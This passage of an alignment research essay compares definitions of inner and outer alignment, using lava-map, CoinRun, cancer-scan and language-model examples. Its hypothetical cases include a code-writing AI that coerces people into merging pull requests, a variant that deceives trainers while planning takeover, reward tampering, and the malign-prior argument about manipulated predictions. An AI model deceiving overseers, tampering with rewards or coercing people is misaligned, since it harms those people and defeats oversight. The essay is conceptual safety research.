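Alice's +100 reward is still outer aligned under this proposal, but the robot is no longer inner aligned, because Shah judges it by whether it behaves well in deployment, where it drives into lava. Under the version he criticised, the reward was also outer aligned, but the robot counted as inner aligned because that version judged its behaviour by the faulty reward.

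Shah's main complaint about Hubinger's definition was that "infinite data" seemed to cover all possible distributions, so anyone defending an objective would have to discuss every situation that could arise. He would rather make any requirement about "all possible situations" part of inner alignment. He also prefers his kind of outer alignment because developers can check it more easily, by working out the best behaviour on the training maps and seeing whether they like it. He thinks it is also closer to what existing methods for improving objectives can guarantee.

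He also suggested a weaker version, in which inner alignment requires only that the system avoid catastrophe in deployment. Outer alignment would then show that a system is useful, and inner alignment that it is safe. Shah accepts that safety ultimately depends on inner alignment in either version, and adds that it would be fine if developers could get it without outer alignment. The cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* is roughly an example, since it stays out of the lava even if the written reward would send it in.

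Under this proposal, a reward of +100 for lava counts as outer aligned just as much as one of −100, so Alice's reward could pass the test and still be bad. The proposal also gives a misleading idea of what went wrong, because the robot generalised the reward correctly and the mistake was in the number Alice chose. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release a particular robot. It matters more if we share Hubinger's hope of finding a good objective now and reusing it with better training methods later, since a better method would only make the robot pursue lava more effectively.

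Some of this disagreement is about how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process, which *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding explicitly. It gives the example of a question-answering system that could improve its answers by kidnapping someone. It seems unreasonable to expect a narrow system's reward to account for kidnapping, but for a system with general abilities, a reward that omits it is incomplete. By the same reasoning, we might excuse Alice for forgetting lava if she is building a lawnmower, but not a robot to explore volcanoes. A reward of +100 for lava is harder to excuse in either case.

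### When the reward is nearly right

So far, Alice's reward has been exactly right in training and badly wrong elsewhere. Many developers instead fit a reward to data, often people's judgements, and get one that is slightly wrong in many places. A small error on the data does not guarantee that a robot optimising the reward will behave nearly as well as possible.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that it doesn't. They measure the error of a learned reward as its average distance from the true reward on the data, as a share of the true reward's range. They measure a policy's *regret* by how far its true return falls short of the best available, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. One of their results gives a sufficient condition for trouble:

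> Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the moves it could ever make have a total probability below ε in the data. Then that policy is optimal under some learned reward whose average error is below ε.

Here a move is an action taken in a particular state. The claim holds because a learned reward can match the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's moves, and give each of those the highest value that the true reward has anywhere. In the paper's setting, runs go on indefinitely and later rewards count for less, so under this learned reward no policy can beat the bad one, which gets the highest possible reward on every move. But the learned reward is wrong only on moves with a total probability below ε, and never by more than the full range, so its average error is also below ε.

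Alice's map shows the same problem more simply. Suppose lava is truly worth −100, and she fits a reward that is correct everywhere except that it gives lava +3. The lava route now earns 10 − 6 + 3 = 7, more than the 6 for the direct route. If one move in 10,000 in her data enters lava, the fitted reward is off by an average of 103 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.01 points per move. But a robot that optimises it takes the lava route and gets a true reward of −96 instead of 6, a loss of 102 points.

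Fluri and colleagues also prove that if every possible move has some probability in the data, a sufficiently small average error does guarantee low regret. This is because the error on any one move can't be larger than the average error divided by that move's share of the data. How small the average error must be therefore depends on the rarest moves. If lava makes up one move in 10,000, Alice must get the average error below 0.01 points to rule out a 100-point mistake about it. If lava never appears in her data, even an average error of zero doesn't rule out that mistake.

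The robot doesn't need a new map for this to happen. The training environment can already contain lava, and optimising the reward sends the robot there more often than it appears in the data. (Policies that affect which inputs they receive cause further problems for the definitions.) Shah's emphasis on behaviour is important here because a learned reward can look very accurate on the data and still encourage terrible behaviour on the training maps. To find out whether the reward is outer aligned in his sense, Alice has to check what an optimal robot would do on those maps, as well as how closely the reward fits her data.

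## A code-writing system and the rewards people would have given

Alice wrote down a reward for lava, so anyone can look up what her robot would receive there, even if it never encounters any. When rewards come from people's judgements, there may be no recorded reward for a new situation, because nobody has asked those people about it.

Shah described such a case in 2023. Developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a programmer can accept ("merge") or reject. The system earns a reward when a programmer finds its pull request useful and merges it. The programmers judge the pull requests correctly throughout training. Once deployed, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements (commands that only display text).

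Shah had asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether the developers had chosen a bad objective or the system had failed to learn a good one, and most called the failure outer misalignment. He also gave them a second version, in which the system notices that it is in training and writes useful code to trick the programmers into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms. Almost all the researchers called this inner misalignment.

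Shah argues that these answers can't both be right, because the second story is just the first with more information. Anyone who thinks the second story is clearly inner misalignment should find the first at least ambiguous. He suspects that researchers say "outer" when a story mentions only the training process, and "inner" when it describes what the model is thinking. Most failures involve both a training process and a model that thinks, so researchers can't classify them this way.

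More charitably, people may have thought the first story was probably outer misalignment, then changed their minds when they learned about the trick. One commenter said he had reasoned roughly like this. Shah doubted that many others had, since he expected most researchers to find the second story fairly likely after hearing the first. His quiz was small and informal, and he notes that people quickly changed their answers once they discussed it. The quiz is some evidence that researchers' first reactions don't follow a single definition, but a careful definition might still give a clear answer.

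### Three rewards for the same merge

Shah considers a definition that compares three objectives. The ideal objective describes the behaviour the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

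It's hard to say what the code-writing system's design objective is. It might be how well the code implements the requested feature, in a programmer's judgement, or how likely the programmer is to merge it. These amounted to the same thing in training, but they differ in a farm.

Suppose each success earns one point. In deployment, a helpful policy writes 20 useful pull requests a day, and programmers merge them all. A coercive policy makes its captives merge 10,000 useless ones a day.

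| What earns the point | Helpful policy | Coercive policy | Verdict on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer judges the code useful, as in training | 20 | 0 | The farm gives no reason to fail it |
| Someone presses the merge button | 20 | 10,000 | Fails |
| Nothing, because no reward is defined in a farm | 20 | undefined | None |

On the first reading, the system has learned the wrong lesson from a reasonable objective. The objective could still fail, because another policy might seize other people's computers and write 10,000 *useful* pull requests a day, and a programmer who looked only at the code would approve them all.

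On the second reading, the physical process of people clicking "merge" defines the reward, so the system does exactly what the objective rewards. One commenter leaned towards this view. He thought the developers had left the reward ill-defined, and he counted both of Shah's stories mainly as failures to specify it.

On the third reading, we can't say which policy is best. Hubinger had already conceded this difficulty for rewards that aren't well defined over the whole world.

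He chose received inputs partly to avoid counterfactuals, but this case still involves one. The system really does encounter the farm, but the developers stopped giving rewards when training ended, so the counterfactual is about the reward they would have given.

If we count only training inputs, the first two readings agree, because every merge in training was someone's free choice to accept useful code. But a system that will later build farms can tie for the best score in training, so the objective fails if we judge it by what the optimal systems go on to do. If we count all possible inputs, we have to settle what the reward would be in many more strange situations.

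### When the reward is a program

The counterfactual is much clearer in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

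The same reward program can run on these new levels, so nobody has to imagine what a judge would have said about them. The program gives no reward for reaching the end without the coin. Going for the coin is therefore still the best policy, and the agent's failure is not evidence that the reward was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats the goal in CoinRun as correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin.

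The fix is consistent with this explanation. Langosco and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the training levels. The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of those levels.

Sometimes the agent can even see the reward in the new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers substitute a partner that always visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent keeps following, even though it can observe the penalties it repeatedly receives.

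Even when the reward is written as a program, it can be unclear which objective the agent was trained on. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem. They call this a failure *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. A program that rewards anything yellow and one that rewards any line would have given the same rewards throughout training. To decide which objective the agent was trained on, we would have to look at the code or ask the programmer what they meant.

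### Judging only the feedback that people gave

Under an alternative definition that Shah considered, a failure is outer misalignment if people gave bad feedback on the training data, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the system still generalised badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes specification gaming, a common name for outer misalignment failures, as cases where the rewards *provided* to a system encourage bad behaviour.

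This removes the question of what reward a captive programmer's click on the farm would have earned, because there were no farms in training.

Considering only the inputs a system actually receives still leaves some counterfactuals, because we have to consider actions the system didn't take in those situations. Shah's example is a pull request that leaves out a requested feature to avoid a security vulnerability. If the programmers would have turned it down instead of recognising it as the better choice, their feedback was worse than it looked, even if the system never tried it. These counterfactuals are easier to handle than the farm, since the developers could write that pull request themselves and show it to the same programmers.

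Someone also has to decide what "good feedback" means, and this changes the verdicts:

- If good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones, both of Shah's stories are inner misalignment, because the programmers only ever approved useful code.
- If good feedback rewards good outputs only when the system chose them for the right reasons, the second story becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to trick them. The first story is ambiguous, since it doesn't mention the system's reasons.

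So almost everyone's answer to the second story is right by only one of the two standards. What programmers can see depends partly on their tools, which weakens the objection that the stricter standard is unfair to those who can see only the code. Some training methods already reward more than results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses approval feedback, in which a trusted overseer rewards good reasoning and planning, but adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit this.

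The main advantage of Shah's alternative is that each diagnosis suggests a remedy. If the feedback was bad, developers can improve it. If the system generalised badly, they can train it on more varied situations or change how it generalises. But if they decide that the objective was wrong about farms and correct it only there, the rewards in training stay the same, so they get the same system as before.

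The distinction works less well when both things go wrong. Programmers make mistakes, and a large training set will contain some useless code that somebody merged. Shah has no general answer to how many mistakes it takes before a failure counts as outer misalignment. He recommends that researchers stop trying to sort every failure into one of the two categories.

### Ngo's framings

Ngo had run into similar difficulties in 2022, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. His Framing 1 starts with a policy that gets high reward in training and is then tested in a new environment without further training. The policy may behave incompetently, which is a failure of capability, or it may competently do what people want, in which case it is aligned. If it competently does something undesirable, the failure counts as outer misalignment if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high reward,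 and as inner misalignment if it would give it a low one.

Framing 1 gives the expected answer for CoinRun, where the agent competently runs past the coin and earns nothing. For the farm, it doesn't settle which of the three readings to use. Ngo saw this limitation. He thinks evaluating the original reward in a new environment makes sense if the two environments are fairly similar, such as playing Go against a person instead of a program, or if the reward is fairly general. After a large change, the reward may extend in many reasonable ways, even when people are giving it. He adds that we should worry most about these large changes.

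Ngo also has a third category, reward tampering, in which a policy gets a high reward by interfering with the reward itself. The farm looks like a case of this, though it involves programmers rather than hardware. But he suggests that manipulating human supervisors is similar enough to other misbehaviour that we can treat it as an outer or inner failure for most purposes.

Framing 1.5 classifies misbehaviour by its main cause. Nobody trains the policy further in the new environment, so what it does there depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalises from them. The misbehaviour is an outer failure if it was mainly caused by incorrect training rewards, and an inner failure if it was mainly caused by inductive biases. On this view, Shah's first story is an inner failure, since none of the training rewards was incorrect.

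Both causes contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. It is a clear outer failure if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and a clear inner failure if the bias was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

Ngo's measure could change the verdict on the farm. Suppose that in training the system sometimes pestered programmers until they looked at its code, and they merged the code because it was useful. If penalising those few cases would have prevented the farms, the failure looks more like outer misalignment by this measure, even though every reward went to useful code.

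Framing 1.5 therefore replaces a question about what people would have rewarded with one about what training would have produced. Developers can investigate the second question by changing the rewards and training again, although this may be expensive. But the answer depends not only on the objective but also on the architecture and the training algorithm, and Hubinger had defined outer alignment to be independent of both.

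### Rewards that had no effect

Another commenter on Shah's scenario thought he was worrying about the wrong problem. The commenter said developers often do know what reward they would have given, because they can run the reward program on a new case or ask the people who gave the feedback. But a reward in a situation that never came up in training had no causal influence on the model, so the commenter thought it was silly to use that reward to classify the model's failures. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical.

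CoinRun shows how strong this objection is. One reward program could pay 10 for touching the coin, and another could pay 10 for reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin always stands in training. Both programs give the same rewards throughout training, so if we train an agent with each, using the same random numbers, we get two identical networks. Both agents run past the coin when it is somewhere else. We would have to call this an inner failure for the first agent and an outer failure for the second, although the agents and their training experience are the same.

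A natural reply is that Hubinger's definition is meant for judging objectives, not for explaining why a particular model misbehaved. The two programs do differ as objectives, and although the difference in their rewards had no effect on the first agent, it could have a large effect on an agent trained by the next person to use them. If she put some of the coins in random places, the first program would teach her agent to collect coins, while the second would still reward it for running to the end.

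This seems right to me for CoinRun. The objection shows that we shouldn't diagnose a model's failure by looking up a reward it never received, but we can still use that reward to compare objectives. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* draws a similar distinction between using the terms to describe ways AI might go wrong and using them to describe conditions that one type of safety proposal would have to meet.

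The reply is less convincing for the code-writing system, because there is no program to pass on. The next developer would inherit a practice of showing code to programmers and rewarding merges. If her system found a way to threaten a programmer into merging its code during training, the merge would earn a reward unless she had added a rule against counting such merges. This favours the second reading, on which pressing the button earns the point and the objective fails.

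### Must an objective be right everywhere?

An argument by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, shows a serious problem with the second reading. In his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner points out that any objective has to run on something physical. Suppose a procedure reliably produces huge numbers when an AI does what people want. An AI with enough influence over the world could get even larger numbers by altering the procedure. Penalties for tampering may not help, because they apply only until the tampering succeeds, and the AI can make up for them afterwards. If the physical procedure is the objective, no objective is outer aligned for a sufficiently capable system.

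If we say instead that the objective is an ideal rule that nobody can tamper with, the rule must correctly grade every plan the system is smart enough to consider. Turner calls this requirement an "unrealistic invariant". For the code-writing system, those plans include farms, bribes, blackmail and many schemes that its developers would never think of. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective would give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with what its designers were trying to grade.

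Limiting the definition to the inputs a system actually receives, as Hubinger does, helps less here than we might expect. Building a farm is one of the alternatives an optimal policy has to beat, so the definition still needs a reward for the farm even if no deployed system ever builds one.

Turner thinks developers don't need an objective of this kind. Rewards change a network during training as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel needn't look like the finished statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, and it would be odd to object that the dog could earn unlimited treats by lifting its paws all day.

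Turner gives an example similar to the merge button. A person watches through one-way glass as an AI solves mazes, and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The AI could cheat by replacing the glass with a screen that shows it touching gold coins. Turner says this flaw needn't matter if training has produced an AI that wants gold coins, since it would have no reason to fool the person. He wrote the answer he expected from Hubinger as a dialogue, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his views. In it, Hubinger grants the point in principle but expects that, in practice, developers would need more reward data to rule out other goals, and should still worry about cheating.

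Turner's other evidence comes from people, whose values he thinks don't simply track the reward system in their brains. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to maximise his own reward. Turner infers that human values arose without a reward that was hard to game, and guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the usual approach, enough to double the odds against it. This estimate is suitably modest, because the argument relies on a single kind of mind.

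Saying that the definition judges the objective answers the objection about causes, but it doesn't answer Turner's argument. He can accept that the merge reward is a bad objective and still ask why its developers need a good one. The dog's treats are also a bad objective, yet they may produce a well-trained dog. If he is right, failing the definition is a much weaker reason to reject an objective than Hubinger's approach suggests.

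But the developers would then need another reason to expect that their system won't build farms. Hubinger hoped to provide one by showing that even the models that score best on the objective are safe. Turner would need to understand how particular rewards shape a network, and he doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of this in time. One reader of his essay agreed that rewards shape a system without fixing its goals, but thought this made alignment harder because it gives developers even less control over the result.

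## Prediction when the best answer depends on how often inputs occur

Nobody could say what reward the code-writing system would have earned for its farms. But even when every answer has a clear score, an input may have no single best answer, because the right answer can differ from one occasion to the next. Wentworth put this problem to Hubinger in 2020, using the example of a system that diagnoses cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't always contain enough information for a diagnosis, so two patients could have identical scans although only one has cancer. No function can be right about both, because it gives the same output for the same input.

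Hubinger had said that frequencies don't matter in supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answers), because perfect loss requires the correct answer on every data point, however rare. This holds for the electronic lock, where each of the eight inputs had one right answer. But when identical scans have different labels, a system does best by giving the more common label, which depends on which patients we count.

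Suppose that among patients whose scans look a certain way, 30% have cancer in the training data and 60% have it in deployment. This could happen if the training scans came from a screening programme for people without symptoms, and the hospital then used the system on patients whose doctors already suspected cancer. If deployment supplies a share d of these scans, the proportion with cancer is

> 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.6 × d = 0.3 + 0.3d,

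which rises above one half once d is more than two thirds. Wentworth mentioned two possible mixes, one with 98% training data and one with 25%, and they give opposite answers.

| Share of these scans from training | Share with cancer | Best single label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | no cancer |
| 98% | 30.6% | no cancer |
| 25% | 52.5% | cancer |
| 0% | 60% | cancer |

Specifying "infinite data" doesn't determine the mix of training and deployment scans. Wentworth pointed out that a dataset could contain infinitely many deployment scans while their share of the total shrinks towards zero. In that case, the best label in the limit is the one that suits training.

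The best answer still depends on the mix if the system reports a probability instead. Under the usual loss for probabilities, the best report is the share of patients with cancer, which is different for every mix. But the dependence is sometimes harmless. If a missed cancer counts as four times as bad as a false alarm, the best label is "cancer" whenever the probability of cancer is above 20%, so the best label is the same for every mix in the table.

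Under Hubinger's received-inputs definition, the problem may not arise in practice, because MRI images contain so much detail that a real system will probably never receive the same one twice. Each scan it receives then has one right label, so the optimal model is right about every patient, even those whose scans don't show whether they are ill. The definition also gives strange results if identical scans do recur. Suppose there were 10,000 of them in training. Over the system's whole life, "no cancer" is the best label unless the hospital goes on to use the system on more than 20,000 other such scans, so the best label for the first patient depends on when the hospital stops using the system.

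### Hubinger's reply

Wentworth complained that assuming the true label is always a fixed function of the input, and that the learner can represent that function, removes everything that makes generalisation difficult in practice. Hubinger answered, "Yes—that's the point." He wanted a definition of outer alignment that excludes generalisation issues.

Wentworth replied that a definition should separate those issues from the choice of objective, and that Hubinger's definition works only when they never arise. If seeing every input once isn't enough to prevent generalisation errors, the definition will attribute them to the objective. For instance, a system that is optimal on the mix with 98% training data predicts "no cancer" for all these patients, and in the hospital it is wrong about 60% of them. The definition would treat the objective as faulty because the system is optimal on the data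 we counted, even though nothing is wrong with an objective that rewards correct diagnoses.

Wentworth seems right about this, but he had already suggested a fix in the same discussion by proposing to judge models on the deployment distribution. "Cancer" is then the best label, and a system that learned to output "no cancer" has generalised badly. To apply this version, we also have to know how often each kind of patient will come to the hospital.

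He also argued that the problem extends to images that aren't identical. Real learners search only some of the possible functions and treat many different images alike, so they have to compromise between those images too. This explains why frequencies matter so much in practice. It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, which compares all functions, including ones that can tell any two images apart.

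A system may also misdiagnose a scan by mistake, so scans are an awkward test of what it is trying to do. In a comment on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Shah asked whether an image classifier would still be outer aligned if its loss function swapped the labels for dogs and cats, or labelled humans as gorillas. He thought we can call a system safe if it has no unsafe action available, but that it is meaningless to ask whether such a system is aligned. Language models are a better test because they can write arguments, instructions and working code.

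### Prompts that nobody has written

Each patient either has cancer or doesn't, whether or not a scan shows it, but most prompts that someone could give a language model have no recorded continuation. With 10,000 common words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, and people have written hardly any of them. Prompts that the model actually receives can also lack a recorded continuation. When someone types half a sentence and lets the model finish it, nobody finds out how that person would have ended it, so the records don't show which prediction was best.

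Finnveden compares language models with systems whose right answers come from an outside source. A program can check who won a game of chess, and we can check a forecast of what a camera will record against what it does record. When people label pictures, we can ask what they would have said about a picture they never saw, much as we asked what reward the programmers would have given. We can suppose that the picture is the only thing in the world that changes.

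We can't do this with text. Finnveden's example is the prompt "Hi I'm Lukas and…", where most of the model's work is to infer who would write such a thing, and in what kind of world. He uses notation from the study of causation to explain the difference:

- p(y | x) is how often y follows x among people who do write x.
- p(y | do(x)) is how often people would continue with y if we made them start with x.

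Suppose 1% of all writers live in Sweden, but 20% of those who introduce themselves as Lukas do. Let x be the introduction as Lukas and y the statement that the writer lives in Sweden. Then p(y | x) is 20%, while p(y | do(x)) is about 1%, because do(x) means the writer is made to type the name Lukas, whoever they are. A language model learns to estimate p(y | x). To define a perfect estimate for every prompt, we need a complete distribution of text, including text that nobody has written.

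### Three sources of missing text

Finnveden considers three ways to extend the distribution beyond the text we have. One is to ask how people would continue a prompt if they became very good at predicting the training data. This keeps the standard close to human judgement, but it doesn't suit systems that predict better than people can. Suppose the training text includes thousands of blood tests with later diagnoses, which contain a pattern too complicated for any person to find. A model that used the pattern would make more accurate predictions about new patients, but this standard would rate those predictions as worse. Finnveden thinks some version of the idea could be good, perhaps using a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for extending human judgement beyond what people could do unaided. But we would have to solve many other alignment problems before we could be confident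 in it.

Another option is to define perfect prediction using quantum physics. We pick a moment in the past, such as when the internet began, and consider every way the world could have developed since then through random quantum events. Quantum theory gives each of these possible worlds a weight. We keep only the worlds that in 2020 contained a model with the same design and training data as GPT-3, the language model Finnveden was discussing. Most of these worlds also contain text that the researchers didn't use in training. We define perfect prediction by how often each continuation occurs in that text, counting each world in proportion to its weight.

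Defining the best prediction by how often inputs occur works better than one might expect, because GPT-3's training data records so much about our world that any world with the same data must be very similar to ours, though it would still differ in many small details. If people in 70% of the relevant cases continue a prompt in one way, the best prediction assigns that continuation a probability of 70%.

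Finnveden is wary of how contrived this is. He thinks we would have wanted a way to define these counterfactuals even if quantum mechanics hadn't provided one. He also sees a possible problem with extending the approach to questions that people answer. Someone might ask about the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he wrote. That question would be so unlikely in 2020 that the worlds containing it might be very strange, and a perfect predictor would have to answer as if it were in one of them. A commenter added that the definition can't be complete without a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have.

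The remaining option is to start from a universal prior and update it on the training data. A *prior* is a set of probabilities that someone assigns before seeing evidence, and a universal prior covers every pattern a computer program could produce.

### How a universal prior works

The best-known universal prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, gives each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. The probability of some data is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what comes next, we keep only the programs whose output matches the data so far and compare the total weight of those that print each continuation.

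Suppose just three programs fit, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If the shortest predicts that the next digit is 0 and the other two predict 1, the prior gives 0 a probability of 32/41, or 78%.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. No computer can calculate them exactly. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the predictions of different priors converge as data increases, but after training on a finite dataset, they may still differ greatly on an unusual prompt.

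For language models, the most worrying cost of this option is that the prior may be *malign*, meaning that beings with their own goals could influence its predictions. The argument comes from Christiano, and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out in detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, takes only a few bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading output from the grid. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
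2. Intelligent beings in one of these universes could work out that their world is simple, and that what they do therefore affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.
3. If they want influence over other worlds, they can simulate ours and put correct predictions of our data wherever the program reads its output. The program then fits everything we have seen.
4. When someone here uses the prior to make an important decision, they change the prediction to suit themselves. If we asked which computer program to run next, for example, they might have it predict one that serves their goals.

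An honest program, which simulates our own universe, is not necessarily shorter than one that goes through another universe first, because it has to specify where in our universe the data are as well as the laws of physics. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the prior doesn't include the assumption that a computer in our world is running it. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. Simulators in another universe care about places where someone is making decisions, so a program that goes through their universe can leave out some of the information about location.

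Xu makes a very rough estimate of the simulators' advantage. They can concentrate on worlds that use a version of the prior that favours them, which he guesses gives them a factor of a million to a billion. Concentrating on important decisions gives them perhaps another factor of a thousand. Together, these factors are equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length, which shows why a small difference in length is important.

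Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and the simulators' program has 995. The simulators' program gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight because it is five bits shorter. Both programs make the same predictions on all the data so far, but at a decisive prompt the honest program predicts A and the simulators' program predicts B. If no other program matters, the prior gives B a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

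### Doubts about the argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then changes its behaviour must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains only the simple laws of another universe, and that beings who evolve there decide when to change its behaviour.

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he lists many things that would have to be true. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about worlds they can never visit. The hypothesis that simulators will intervene also loses probability as time passes without an intervention. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

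A commenter on his post was reassured by a mathematical guarantee. The honest program's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the whole prior assigns the true data a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and its total loss over all predictions is at most 1,000 bits. The commenter noted that a similar guarantee holds for a prior restricted to programs of limited length and running time, which a computer can run. Another commenter replied that the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors occur. In our example, the prior assigns the true answer A a probability of 1/33 at the decisive prompt, a loss of only about 5 bits. The guarantee would allow almost 200 errors of that size, and a single one may do lasting harm if the decision is irreversible.

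*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a question posted in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, points out that the argument also requires that using a prior take more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency.

The argument may still be relevant to real language models, even though nobody can run the full universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's post thought it would apply to any powerful system that prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as predictions of its own observations, and can reason about which simulators are likely. According to Xu, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. Whether a real network would ever reason this way is much less clear than the conclusion about the prior.

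### An outer problem or an inner one?

In his 2020 overview of proposals, Hubinger treated malign priors as an outer alignment problem. He assumed that perfect prediction means updating a universal prior on the data. If that prior is malign, even a perfect predictor is dangerous, so proposals that train a model to predict scientific data probably aren't outer aligned.

Finnveden disagrees. A system that imitates a person has to predict what the person will do and then do it, so if relying on prediction is a fault, imitative amplification has it too. Yet Hubinger thought that imitative amplification was probably outer aligned.

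His main argument is that updating a universal prior doesn't give perfect prediction. Different universal priors give different predictions, so some are more accurate than others. Under Hubinger's own received-inputs definition, if A is the right answer at the decisive prompt, the optimal model predicts A, and a model that assigns 97% probability to B isn't optimal. The simulators can gain influence only by making the predictions worse. A model that answers every scientific question correctly can't manipulate anyone, because any change to an answer would make it wrong.

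The danger remains because developers can't tell during training whether their model is optimal. The simulators can correctly predict all the training data and any examples held back for testing, and only deviate once people rely on the system. Finnveden compares this to the inner alignment worry about models that behave well only to get through training, and he wants to put both in the same category.

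Shah agreed, and thought there was a simpler argument. Solomonoff's method is a way of learning, whereas Hubinger's definition is about the lowest possible loss. With infinite data the method isn't malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language we choose. The worry is that after a finite amount of data, malign programs might take over before the correct one wins.

The verdict on an objective that rewards accurate prediction therefore depends on how we choose the right answer to the decisive prompt.

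| What decides the best answer | Which models are optimal | Verdict on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training data | Those that later predict A and those that later predict B | fails |
| What the system actually encounters, where A is right | Only those that predict A | passes |
| A universal prior, for every possible prompt | Those that give B 97% | fails |

This breaks the rule that an objective which passes on received inputs must also pass on all inputs. That rule relied on each input having its own best answer, but here extending the distribution changes the best answer to an input we had already counted.

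A commenter suspected that Finnveden was changing the definition because the existing one made outer alignment too hard. Finnveden replied that Hubinger's footnote already makes malign priors an inner alignment problem. That seems right when the correct prediction eventually becomes known, but the footnote helps less when the task is to predict the rest of a sentence that nobody will ever finish. Finnveden has to choose a distribution for that case, and he rejects the universal prior partly because almost nothing would be outer aligned under it.

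He defends choosing definitions by how useful they are. Researchers could first design a system that would be aligned if training always produced optimal performance, and then look for a training method that gets close enough. No design could complete the first step if optimal performance, as defined, were malign. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but he chose the standard partly to make it possible for something to count as outer aligned, so the verdict that prediction does is less of a discovery.

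Shah agreed about malign priors but still disliked the definition, mainly because it is hard to say which distribution it refers to. The cancer scan example supports his objection, because the best label for a scan depends on the distribution even when we know every patient's diagnosis.

### What if we are in a simulation?

Finnveden's answer raises a further difficulty, because we might be living in a simulation ourselves. He mainly worries about the reverse mistake, in which a system in the real world thinks it is probably in a simulation. It would then predict whatever it expects the imagined simulators to do, so their supposed wishes would influence real events. He classifies this as another inner alignment problem. On his account, an outer aligned system that isn't in a simulation acts as if it isn't in one.

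One commenter found this unsatisfying because, if nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in a simulation, a system can meet this standard only by assuming that it isn't in one. The commenter considered such a system defective and thought it was a good general rule not to make an AI assume things that might be false.

Finnveden replied that if malign simulators really do control our world, a system that predicts it accurately isn't being tricked, since the simulators could make our AI systems do whatever they liked anyway. He added that infinite data would include cases where simulators interfere, so a perfect predictor could distinguish a world with interfering simulators from one without them. He accepts that no real system will have infinite data. His standard also doesn't require every system to be certain about whether it is in a simulation. If developers trained a system to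 imitate Finnveden, it would give some probability to being in one, because he does.

The commenter came to accept that malign priors are an inner alignment problem, but pointed out that they might be an outer one too. The commenter still thought Hubinger's footnote rules them out only if our world isn't a simulation.

The objection shows that the received-inputs definition requires an optimal model to be right about its situation, whether or not it has any evidence, just as the optimal scan reader has to be right about patients whose scans look the same. We can define perfect performance this way, but we shouldn't use it to decide what a real system should believe. A real scan reader should be unsure about an ambiguous scan, and a real language model may have good reason to be unsure about its situation.

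### Prediction without a prior

Another commenter thought the question needed restating, because "prediction" isn't a well-defined objective. Even if we specify how to score each prediction, we need a prior to determine what score to expect on data the model hasn't seen. We can ask whether a combination of score and prior is outer aligned. But if the combination has to discourage models with goals of their own, it must solve the inner alignment problem to be outer aligned, and "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" no longer describe separate tasks.

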